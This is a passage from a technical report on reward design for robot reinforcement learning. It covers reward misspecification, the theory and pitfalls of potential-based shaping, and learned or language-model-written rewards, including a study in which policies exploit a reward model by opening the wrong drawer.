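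After retraining, the success rate for placing rose from 15.8% to 21.6% in simulation, and success on the whole task rose from 4% to 5.2%. The team retrained only the placing policy, yet success in navigating to the furniture fell from 77.1% to 71% in the same comparison, so chance could explain a change of this size. It is therefore unclear how much the new reward contributed to the gains. The team also tested the new terms together, so the results don't show which ones helped.

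Better object recognition had made a larger difference, raising overall success from 0.8% to 4%. A quarter of the failed placements involved furniture that the robot had misidentified or that lacked a label in the simulator, and changing the reward would not fix those failures.

### Wrong weights and more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of whether more capable agents do worse under a flawed reward. They wrote nine flawed rewards across four simulated settings (traffic, a pandemic, blood sugar control and an Atari game) and trained policy networks of different sizes on each. Larger networks did worse on the true objective in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

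In one case, the true objective was a short average journey time, but the reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp because that kept the average speed higher. For example, suppose ten cars are driving at 30 metres per second. If an eleventh car merges at 20 and slows the others to 27, the average speed is 26.4. If it stays on the ramp, the average is 27.3, even though its passengers never arrive.

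Four of the nine rewards measured the right things but gave them the wrong weights, and only one of these led to worse results in larger networks, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong thing or covered too small an area. This suggests that choosing the wrong quantity is more dangerous than choosing the wrong weight, though nine cases are too few to be sure. Wrong weights can also do harm later in training. In the Atari game, larger networks did no worse with a reward that penalized jerky movement too little, but longer training eventually lowered the true score.

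None of these experiments involved a physical robot, and more recent evidence from robotics does not test the idea directly. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026), the AI model Claude ran more than 70 experiments on a simulated four-legged robot, adjusting the robot's reward along the way. In a late round, Claude raised the weights for following a commanded speed, but the speed error did not fall below the previous best of 0.263. Total reward is a poor guide in such comparisons because larger weights give the same walk a higher score.

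The study also compared two training methods on the same reward. One produced a robot that walked and scored more than 60, while the other produced a robot that stood still to avoid falling and scored less than 10. The reward already favoured walking, so the solution in this case was a better training method. The closest robotics parallel to Pan and colleagues' result is still the navigation agent that kept re-entering the goal area, where the flaw did more damage with the larger network.

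## Potential-based shaping, what it guarantees and where the guarantee ends

Weights are hard to choose because almost any shaping term can change which behaviour earns the most. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever its weight. The designer gives each state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), a number for how promising the state is. A move from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns an extra

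$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The repaired turning reward in *OVRL-V2* was a difference of this kind. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

### Why the shaping rewards cancel

Suppose a robot passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0).$$

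Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after *T* steps only γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀) is left. The first term shrinks to zero if the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the first term is zero as long as the final state has a potential of zero. Either way, shaping changes the return by −Φ(*s*₀), which the robot cannot influence because it depends only on the starting state.

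This is true of every path, so it is also true of the average over the paths a policy produces in an unpredictable environment. Every policy's expected return from a given start changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen notes that this covers near-optimal policies too. A policy that falls 0.5 short of the best return without shaping also falls 0.5 short with it.

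*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a loop can earn some shaping reward. With γ = 0.99, a robot that steps away from a state with a potential of −8 and comes back earns about 0.16 in shaping. But the loop also delays everything that follows by two steps. The remaining shaping rewards from that state are worth 8 whatever the robot does, and the delay reduces their value by 0.16, so the robot gains no shaping reward overall.

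### The doorway with a potential

In the doorway example, the robot received a reward of 0.2 for each step it waited and 10 for reaching the dock. Suppose the designer removes the reward for waiting and assigns a potential of 5 to the doorway and 0 to every other state, including the dock. With γ = 0.99, the robot still gets an early reward of 4.95 for entering the doorway, but each step of waiting there then gives −0.05, and leaving gives −5.

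| Shaping | Wait in the doorway forever | Go on to the dock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.2 |
| 0.2 for each step in the doorway | 20 | 8.2 |
| Potential of 5 in the doorway | −5 | 3.2 |

If the robot waits forever, it loses 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, the same amount it loses by leaving, so going on is still better by 8.2. A potential of 500 would leave the same gap. Potentials between the doorway and the dock would change when the robot loses the 5, but not how much it loses.

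### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved that any added term of another form changes the best policy in some environment, so no other form is safe without further assumptions about the environment. For example, without discounting, if a shaping term is not a difference in potential, two routes between the same two states can earn different amounts of shaping. Suppose the left route earns 3 more than the right. In an environment where the right route is better for the task by 2, the shaped reward favours the left. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner and colleagues, 2022) showed that the potential-based form is still necessary even if the guarantee has to hold for only a much smaller set of environments.

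Despite the converse, a term that is not potential-based can be harmless in a particular environment. A reward of 0.05 per step in the doorway is not potential-based, but going on to the dock still gives a higher return than staying there (8.2 against 5). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the wider range of changes that preserve the best policies in a single known environment. For example, a designer who knows the best action in each state can lower the reward for all other actions without changing the best policy. Potential-based shaping does not require this knowledge, which would make reinforcement learning largely unnecessary.

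### An ideal potential and a ruinous reward

A natural choice of potential is the value of each state, the return the best policy would earn from there. In the doorway example with only the docking bonus, the value is 8.2 in the doorway and rises to 10 at the dock, just before the robot chooses to stop.

With these values as potentials, every step along the best path earns exactly 0, because the value grows by about 1% per step and discounting cancels that growth. The final stop also earns 0, because a drop of 10 in potential cancels the bonus of 10. Waiting in the doorway earns −0.08 per step. The robot can therefore tell a good action from a bad one by the immediate reward alone, without learning about distant consequences.

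Now suppose the designer gives the robot the value itself as a reward at every step. Waiting in the doorway yields 8.2 per step, for a return of 818, while driving to the dock and stopping there yields a return of only about 173. The robot's best option is to drive up to the dock and never stop, for a return of about 983. Marklund and colleagues' degree of conflation would be at its maximum, since the reward consists entirely of value.

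### Shaping as a first guess

The potential can also be understood as a set of initial estimates. Many learning algorithms store a *Q-value* for each action in each state, an estimate of the return that follows from taking it. After each step, the algorithm Q-learning moves the estimate part of the way towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action.

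*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards with one that receives none but whose initial Q-values are higher by the potential Φ(*s*). Given the same experience, both learners make identical updates to their Q-values throughout training.

The doorway shows why. Suppose the first learner's estimates all start at 0. When it enters the doorway, it receives 4.95 and finds its estimate too low by 4.95. The second learner receives nothing, but its estimates for the doorway start at 5, so it expects 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 from entering and makes the same correction. The two sets of estimates therefore always differ by Φ(*s*). This difference is the same for every action in a given state, so the learners also choose actions in the same way, provided that their selection rule depends only on the differences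 between the estimates for that state's actions, as the most common rules do.

A potential is therefore an initial estimate that experience gradually corrects. Wiewiora warns that if the initial estimates are too low, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Sufficiently high estimates avoid this in deterministic environments.

The equivalence applies to algorithms that store their estimates in a table. *A Unified Framework* cautions against assuming that it holds for neural networks, which most learning robots use. Some methods train a policy together with a *critic*, a second network that estimates future reward. For these methods, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) show in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that potential-based shaping can affect how the policy changes only until the critic has learned to subtract Φ from its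 estimates.

### What happens when an episode ends

The proof requires the leftover term γᵀΦ(*s*_T) to vanish. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which it doesn't. An agent chooses between two final states. One gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the first choice earns 1000γ with shaping and the second earns 100 + 10γ. The wrong choice earns more whenever γ is above about 0.1.

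The docking robot can have the same problem, because it can end the episode anywhere by stopping. Suppose the doorway has a potential of 10, and the designer remembers to set the potential to 0 at the dock but not where the robot fails. The robot then loses only 0.1 by stopping in the doorway. If it goes on to the dock, it gains 8.2 in task reward but loses 10 through shaping, for a total of −1.8, so the best policy is to stop in the doorway.

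Grześ's solution is to count the potential as 0 wherever an episode ends, in success or failure. Ending an episode in the doorway now subtracts the full 10, and docking is again better by 8.2. The doorway keeps its potential of 10 in episodes that continue past it. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step would not be enough, because differences in potential one step earlier would cause the same problem. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) notes that the original proof covered only tasks that never end or that end in a single fixed state, and uses the same rule to restore the guarantee.

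Time limits need more care. If the limit is only a convenience of training, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends crediting the robot with an estimate of what it would have earned afterwards. With shaping, an accurate estimate already includes −Φ(*s*_T). Setting the last potential to 0 as well would subtract it twice. The two settings therefore have to match:

| At the time limit, the program | Potential of the last state | Error in the return |
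|---|---|---|
| Adds no estimate of later reward | Set to 0 | None |
| Adds no estimate of later reward | Kept | γᵀΦ(*s*_T) |
| Adds an estimate of later reward | Kept | None |
| Adds an estimate of later reward | Set to 0 | −γᵀΦ(*s*_T) |

The size of the error depends on the discount factor. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the error is at most about 4% of the largest potential. With γ = 0.999 and the same step limit, it could reach 72%.

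### Leaving out the discount factor

Some programs use the plain difference Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), which equals the theorem's term plus (1 − γ)Φ(*s*′). As with Tan and colleagues' progress scores, the extra term rewards the robot for staying where the potential is high.

When the doorway has a potential of 5, waiting there now returns 0 and going on still returns 3.2. The gap has shrunk from 8.2 to 3.2, but going on is still the best policy. When the potential is 10, going on returns −1.8, so waiting becomes the best policy.

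The effect is different when the potential is negative. The usual navigation reward is a plain difference in potential, where the potential is minus the distance to the goal. The extra term is then a penalty for being far from the goal, equal to 0.08 per step at 8 metres with γ = 0.99. It works much like the step penalty that designers add on purpose.

There is also a practical argument for the plain difference. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that with the discount factor included, a small improvement can earn a negative shaping reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that raises its potential from 5 to 5.04 receives 0.99 × 5.04 − 5, or about −0.01. From 5, it has to gain more than about 0.05 in a single step for a positive shaping reward. A robot that acts 100 times a second may rarely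 gain that much in one step. Over a whole episode these small losses cancel, as the theorem requires, but early in training they can steer the robot the wrong way.

### When the base reward is wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the *base reward*, meaning the reward without the shaping term. If the base reward favours the wrong behaviour, so does the shaped reward.

For example, in the docking runs at the start of the report, run A stopped one move short of the dock after 40 steps, and run B docked after 400. Without the shaping term, run A's return is −0.40, all from step costs, and run B's is −1.5, a bonus of 2.5 minus 4.0 in step costs. Correct potential-based shaping, without discounting, adds 8 to both, so run A's return is still higher by 1.1. To reverse the order, the designer has to lower the step cost or raise the bonus.

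The base reward can also depend on the same measurement as the potential. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the potential is a progress score, and the robot receives its reward of 1 for finishing when that same score reaches 0.95. If the neural network that computes the score rates a half-inserted part as finished, the robot is rewarded for a failure. The theorem then guarantees only that shaping won't change the best policy for that faulty reward.

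### Learning that stops short of the best policy

The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but a robot may never learn that policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) states that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount. In his lecture slides, *Shaping*, Parr (2024) calls the damage limited because the best policy stays the same, but that is little help if training ends before the robot learns it.

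Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this in 160 training runs. In one task, an agent that could see only a small area around itself had to cross a line of lava through a single opening on a 9-by-9 grid. Stepping into the lava ended the episode. They compared a one-sided reward for getting closer with two potentials, one based on straight-line distance and the other on the shortest open path. The table shows the results for the larger field of view, with ten runs per row.

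| Shaping | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 | 22.5% |
| Potential, straight-line distance | 61% | 3 | 53.3% |
| Potential, shortest path | 93% | 0 | 28.9% |
| One-sided, straight-line distance | 0% | 10 | 7.7% |

Both potentials have the same guarantee, but only the one based on the shortest path sped up learning. Its advantage over no shaping was borderline here (*p* = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller field of view (*p* = 0.007). The straight-line potential did not differ significantly from no shaping. Agents with the one-sided reward learned to move in loops, as in the bicycle example.

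The extra deaths come from the rule that the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends. The potentials were negative, rising from −1 at the start towards 0 at the goal. With the straight-line potential, stepping into the lava halfway to the goal therefore raised the potential from −0.5 to 0 and earned the agent 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping adds up to the same amount whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent at the start of training has not learned this yet. On a physical robot, where a collision usually ends the attempt, the same effect could cause more crashes during training.

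In an easier task with an ordinary wall and the smaller field of view, even the shortest-path potential sometimes did harm. Three of ten runs never learned, whereas all ten succeeded without shaping. The failed agents moved in loops until time ran out. Their undiscounted rewards totaled more than those for reaching the goal (2.51 to 2.77 against 2.11 to 2.14), because a negative potential gives a small positive reward for each step standing still. This seemed to explain the loops, but when Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential, which turned the small reward into a small penalty, two of ten runs still failed for reasons they don't know.

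Researchers have also struggled to make shaping more flexible while keeping both the guarantee and faster learning. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed that a published method for learning a potential from any advice a person gives does not leave the best policy unchanged, although it was supposed to. After they corrected the error, good advice no longer sped up learning. They proposed instead applying the advice directly to the robot's choice of actions and reducing its influence to zero during training.

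### Choosing the scale and offset

Müller and Kudenko studied why a sensible potential may fail to help. In Q-learning, if every estimate starts at the same number *Q*₀, the first try of an action raises its estimate only if

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) > (1-\gamma)\,Q_0.$$

For shaping to guide early exploration, steps to more promising states should pass this test and other steps should fail it. Which steps pass depends on the base reward and the initial estimates as well as the potential.

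Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the initial value estimates are 0, and the potential ranges from 0 to 1. Shaping adds less than 1 to any step, so even a good action's estimate falls below 0 at first, and the agent moves on to actions it hasn't tried. Müller and Kudenko fix this by adding a constant to the potential of every state except those where an episode ends. With γ = 0.95, a constant of −20 adds 1 to every step that doesn't end the episode, which cancels the −1 reward.

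The drawback is a reward of 19 to 20 for ending the episode in any state. In the grid world, agents received this reward even when an episode ran out of time. Some agents kept returning to a place where time had run out before, and with this constant, agents learned either very quickly or not at all. In a version with no step penalty and a reward only at the goal, agents learned within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched the initial estimates.

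Making the potential larger is no substitute. If a state next to the dock has a potential of 12 and docking earns 10, the final step earns −2 after shaping. The theorem still holds, but the first time the robot docks, the step looks like a mistake. Müller and Kudenko show that, to avoid this when initial estimates are 0, the potential has to stay below the reward for reaching the goal.

Even with the ideal potential, how well an agent learns depends on its starting estimates. On a 25-by-25 grid with the true values as potentials, agents whose estimates started at −1 or 1 failed to learn the route within 100,000 steps. Agents whose estimates started at 0 learned quickly, and those starting at 0.01 did better still.

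The offset also mattered in both tests with neural networks. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and each step carries a penalty of 1, only two of the offsets tested gave reliable solutions. One was zero, and the other cancelled the step penalty and gave the best policies. In the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, agents learned faster than without shaping when the offset was zero or reduced the reward for each step, but their performance stayed close to zero when it added reward. These are small simulated problems, so the results don't show how much the offset matters for a robot.

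### A test on a humanoid robot

Ng and colleagues reported that shaping greatly reduced learning time in grid worlds. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, found a different benefit when they trained a simulated MIT Humanoid robot to run. Their base reward encouraged the robot to follow speed commands, move smoothly and use little effort. Three shaping terms encouraged an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned leg joints. One version added these terms directly to the reward at every step, and the other used them as potentials.

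Over ten runs of each version, the potentials led to slightly faster learning and a slightly higher base reward. They reduced the variance between runs more clearly, to 0.95, compared with 1.91 for the direct terms and 2.03 for no shaping. The largest difference appeared when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its normal size. With large weights on the direct terms, the robot satisfied those terms at the expense of the base reward. This was worst for the term that rewarded an upright body, because a running robot leans and sways. The potentials gave similar results over a much wider range of weights, which would save a designer much of the trial and error described earlier.

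The direct reward influenced the robot's height more strongly than the potential-based term did. With the direct reward, the robot's average height was 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target. With the same formula used as a potential, it ran at a height of 0.639 metres.

Jeon and colleagues found training unstable with the discount factor in the shaping term, so they used the plain difference in potential and accepted the loss of the theorem's strict guarantee. With their discount factor of 0.99, this adds 1% of the potential to the theorem's shaping reward at each step. That addition is small compared with a direct reward of the same weight, which may be why the results were still so insensitive to the weights.

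The benchmark also shows that shaping can affect the result through the learning process. Without shaping, the robot tended to run with its legs turned inward, probably because this helped it avoid falling early in training, and it often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected the gait. The direct terms may have done so by changing which gait earned the most reward. The potentials hardly changed that, so they more likely helped the robot find a better gait that the base reward already favoured.

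## Shaped rewards learned from data or written by language models

A shaping term requires a numerical measure of progress on the task. A training program with a map can calculate the distance to a dock, but no comparable formula gives how close a crumpled shirt is to being folded. Researchers therefore train neural networks to estimate progress from camera images, or ask a language model to write the reward as a program. Both methods save work, but each has its own kinds of mismatch. A learned score may be high for behaviour that only looks like progress. Generated code can contain any of the faults of a hand-written reward, and perhaps nobody has thought through each term.

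### How a video becomes a progress score

A *learned reward model* is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and returns a score. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the designs. Some models take a single image, and others take several frames or a pair of images from before and after an action. The output may be a degree of progress, a probability of success, or a choice of which of two states is closer to the goal.

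Few videos come with progress labels, so researchers often use elapsed time instead. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) take eleven evenly spaced frames from each video of a successful attempt and label them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. They train a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from large amounts of text and images, to predict these labels from a frame and a task description. When a robot later practises a new task, the training program sends the model a camera image every few steps and uses its output as the reward until the next query.

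Elapsed time is a rough guide to progress. Suppose a robot takes ten seconds to put a cup on a plate: six to reach the cup, one to grasp it and three to carry it over. The frame at six seconds is labelled 0.6, although the robot hasn't touched anything yet. The frame at nine seconds is labelled 0.9 and shows the gripper holding the cup above the plate. The network can fit that label by recognising the gripper's position alone, and then an empty gripper above the plate also scores 0.9. Videos of successes contain no examples that would correct this error. On test data, Wu and colleagues' model came within 0.2 of the time label for 51% of frames, compared with 42% for the same network before this training.

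A learned reward can also inherit people's mistakes. The simulated claw described earlier, which only appeared to grasp an object, comes from a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues in which a network learned the reward from human judgements. Even a network that predicted those judgements perfectly would have rewarded the claw for appearing to grasp the object.

### Reward code from a language model

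*EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for rewards written by language models. It gives GPT-4 a simulator's source code and a task description, and GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions. The system trains policies with each candidate and scores them with a *fitness function*, a separate program that measures how well a policy does the task. GPT-4 then receives the best candidate, with a summary of how each reward term changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. Ma and colleagues ran five rounds per search, for a total of 80 candidates, and five searches per task. The final rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

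This is the same trial and error that Booth and colleagues found among human designers, but automated and with a fixed test. If a reward made the robot wait in a doorway, the robot's fitness score would be low and the search would discard that reward. However, the search can reject a reward only for faults that the fitness function detects. If the function for the cup example only checked whether the cup was 10 cm above the table, in a simulator where cups don't break, a reward that taught the robot to crush the cup while lifting it would pass. A search through 80 candidates is also more likely to find such a reward than a designer who tries three or four.

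*Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (Turcato, Iovino and colleagues, 2025) presents ARCHIE, a system that avoids repeated rounds by having GPT-4 write the shaping terms and the tests for success and failure in one go. The paper illustrates the risk with a reward that a language model might write for pushing an object: the negative of the object's distance from the target, plus a bonus for touching it. In a small simulation where the agent was always touching the object, it learned much better with a bonus of 1 than with a bonus of 10. The larger bonus made the rewards at good and bad positions almost the same in relative terms.

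To stop the shaping terms from outweighing the task, ARCHIE sets the reward for success by a formula:

$$R = 10 \cdot T \cdot \max(b,\, 1).$$

Here *T* is the maximum number of steps and *b* is the sum of the bonuses at the moment of success. If an attempt can last 200 steps and the bonuses add up to 2 per step, the robot earns 4,000 for succeeding and at most 400 for waiting. This works as long as each bonus is at least as high at the moment of success as at any earlier step. It can fail if the robot has to let go of the object at the end. For example, if the only bonus is 20 per step for touching the object, *b* is 0 when the robot lets go, so it earns 2,000 for succeeding but 4,000 for holding on for all 200 steps.

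If GPT-4 also writes the test for success, the same mistake can affect both training and evaluation. For example, if its code treats "put the box on the shelf" as "raise the box above 30 cm", the robot can earn the success reward by holding the box in the air, and an evaluation that uses the same code will count this as a success. Eureka's fitness functions came from existing benchmarks, so a mistake in GPT-4's reward did not carry over to the test.

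Zhang and colleagues note that reward code usually needs exact information such as object positions, which a simulator provides but a real workplace often does not. A learned reward model can work from camera images alone, which makes it attractive for real robots.

### Opening the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) tests what a robot learns from two reward models. Robometer uses eight frames from an attempt to estimate the probability that the attempt succeeded. RoboReward-8B grades an attempt from 1 to 5.

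In the first task, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. Luo and colleagues counted an unsuccessful attempt as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. They took these measurements from the simulator, and the reward models had no access to them. The starting policy, which had learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-drawer failures in 14.1%.

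Each training run had 5,040 practice attempts, and each final policy made 512 test attempts. In the control runs, the reward was how far the robot had actually opened the middle drawer, up to the required 54 mm. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
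| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Judged by success rate alone, the learned rewards appeared to work. But an attempt can succeed even if the robot also pulls out the upper drawer. Including these successes, the share of attempts that pulled the upper drawer further open rose by 15.7 points with Robometer and 5.0 points with the control. Luo and colleagues later added three runs for each of these two rewards, bringing the total to eight each. Across these runs, wrong-drawer failures rose by 8.3 points more with Robometer than with the control (*p* = 0.0002).

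Robometer's published recipe subtracts 1 from the robot's reward at each step, adds the predicted progress, which is at most 1, and ends the episode when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. The robot gains nothing by waiting, which avoids the doorway problem. But in a related set of attempts, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed the 0.6 threshold, compared with 73% of real successes. The failures also passed it earlier, on average at step 236 of 300 rather than step 295, so opening the wrong drawer was a quick way to end the penalties.

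Luo and colleagues looked for the cause by rescoring stored attempts with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero, so Robometer's output depends on the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while failures that had opened the top drawer averaged 0.60, so the scores do not reliably reflect which drawer the instruction names.

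The problem carried over to a physical robot. Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on a real arm and cabinet, with 120 attempts per row:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer failures has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is fairly certain but its size is not.

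### Why successes and wrong-drawer failures rise together

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of training. The policy tries to raise its average score while staying close to its original behaviour. Suppose outcome *i* has a score *sᵢ*, an original share *qᵢ* and a new share *pᵢ*. The policy then maximises

$$\sum_i p_i s_i - \beta \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The second sum measures how far the new mix of outcomes is from the old one, and β sets how much that distance costs. At the best mix, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another cannot increase the total, so *sᵢ* − β ln(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*) must be the same for every outcome. Solving for *pᵢ* gives

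$$p_i = \frac{q_i\, e^{s_i/\beta}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{s_j/\beta}}.$$

Training multiplies the frequency of each outcome by exp(score/β), then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%. A smaller β means stronger optimisation.

Here is an example with β = 0.5 and starting shares like those in the drawer task:

| Outcome | Share before | Score | Multiplier | Share × multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
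| Success | 17% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 34% |
| Wrong object | 14% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 41% |

An outcome becomes more common if its multiplier is above the average (2.50 here). When optimisation is weak, this means its score is above the average score (0.38 here). Wrong-object failures score less than successes but about twice the average, so both become more common and the other failures less common. Luo and colleagues saw this shift with a second starting policy when they compared the same test situations before and after training. Over five Robometer runs, 302 attempts changed from other failures to successes, and 189 from other failures to wrong-drawer failures.

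The stronger the optimisation, the more it matters which of the two outcomes scores higher. The next table shows the shares of successes and wrong-object failures in the example, first with the original scores and then with the scores swapped.

| β | Success 0.80, wrong object 0.75 | Success 0.75, wrong object 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34% and 25% | 31% and 28% |
| 0.1 | 66% and 33% | 42% and 57% |
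| 0.02 | 94% and 6% | 9% and 91% |

With the original scores, wrong-object failures peak at about 35% and then decline, so enough training would remove them. With the scores swapped, success rises, then falls below its starting level of 17%. Luo and colleagues observed such a collapse with a more restricted policy, which could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steer the robot's movements. In the first of two runs with one learning algorithm, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. In the second, successes fell from 10 to 4 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 14 to 53.

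Real attempts with the same outcome differ in score, so Luo and colleagues also applied the rule to individual attempts. They reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts until the average score had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2 points. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The rule is approximate because training also creates new behaviour, which reweighting old attempts can't reproduce.

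### Why overall accuracy hides the fault

One common way to test a reward model is to ask how often it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer did so 85% of the time, which looks good. But 352 of the 424 failures were attempts that mostly made little progress, and only 72 were wrong-drawer failures. Robometer scored successes above the first group 91.4% of the time and above the second group 53.9% of the time, hardly better than chance. The overall figure is the weighted average:

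$$\frac{352}{424} \times 0.914 + \frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 \approx 0.85.$$

Even if every wrong-drawer failure had scored higher than every success, the overall average would still have been 76%. A failure that is rare before training has little effect on this average, but training may make it common.

Luo and colleagues recommend a more specific check before training. Researchers run the starting policy, sort its attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and compare the average scores. In the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61 with Robometer, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, so the check predicts that these failures will become more common during training. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts in their studies, compared with 5,040 in a training run. It only covers the kinds of failure that researchers have thought to define beforehand.

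### A prediction made before training

The second task was a harder test of this check. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position. In practice, it could only make more correct stacks by making fewer wrong ones, or the reverse, so the relevant comparison is between the scores of those two outcomes, and the average over all attempts doesn't matter here.

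Robometer tended to score a stack higher when the cube came from the second of two positions. When the red cube was in the first position and a nearly identical red decoy in the second, correct stacks scored 0.55 on average and wrong ones 0.67. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that training on these scores would produce more wrong stacks. The share of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%, whereas training on true success eliminated them.

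With the two cubes swapped, correct stacks averaged 0.73 and wrong ones 0.52, so the check predicted no increase in wrong stacks. They fell from 18% to zero, and success reached 88%. In a third arrangement, the red cube was back in the first position but the decoy was blue in some attempts. The check again predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell to zero. The reward model, starting policy and instruction were the same in all three arrangements, so a good result in one arrangement is weak evidence of a good result in another.

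Across both tasks, the check gave the right direction in all nine studies. Luo and colleagues made seven of these predictions before training.

### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues fix this by removing the credit for moving objects that the instruction doesn't mention. After each simulated attempt, their program returns those objects to their starting positions, re-renders the camera frames and scores them with Robometer. If the robot wrongly pulled out the upper drawer, for example, the new frames show that drawer in its starting position. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61.

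Training with the repaired reward raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost the same changes as training on true completion produced. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, the repaired reward reduced them to zero and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained with the repaired reward succeeded in 18.3% of attempts and failed on the wrong drawer in 10.8%.

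Two control experiments help explain why this works. Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back did not fix the problem. Withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm reduced the number of successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. This rule was too strict, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer.

The repair needs a simulator during training. It also means the robot loses no reward for disturbing objects not named in the task, which could matter in a home. If the robot knocks over a vase on its way to the drawer, the program puts the vase back before Robometer scores the attempt. The repair doesn't address mistakes with the named object, such as crushing a cup the robot was supposed to lift.

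### Defences in other reward models

Other reward models from 2026 are designed to prevent false high scores, for example by training on failures as well as successes. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) produces collisions, missed grasps and dropped objects in a simulator, and labels each attempt so that progress rises until the mistake and then declines. Training on these failures made the model's progress estimates more accurate, but the paper does not compare policies trained with and without them. On a physical robot, the complete model raised success from 60% to 80% in one task and from 40% to 70% in another. Each figure comes from only ten attempts, and the robot also received a true signal when it completed the task. The simulated mistakes do not include acting on the wrong object.

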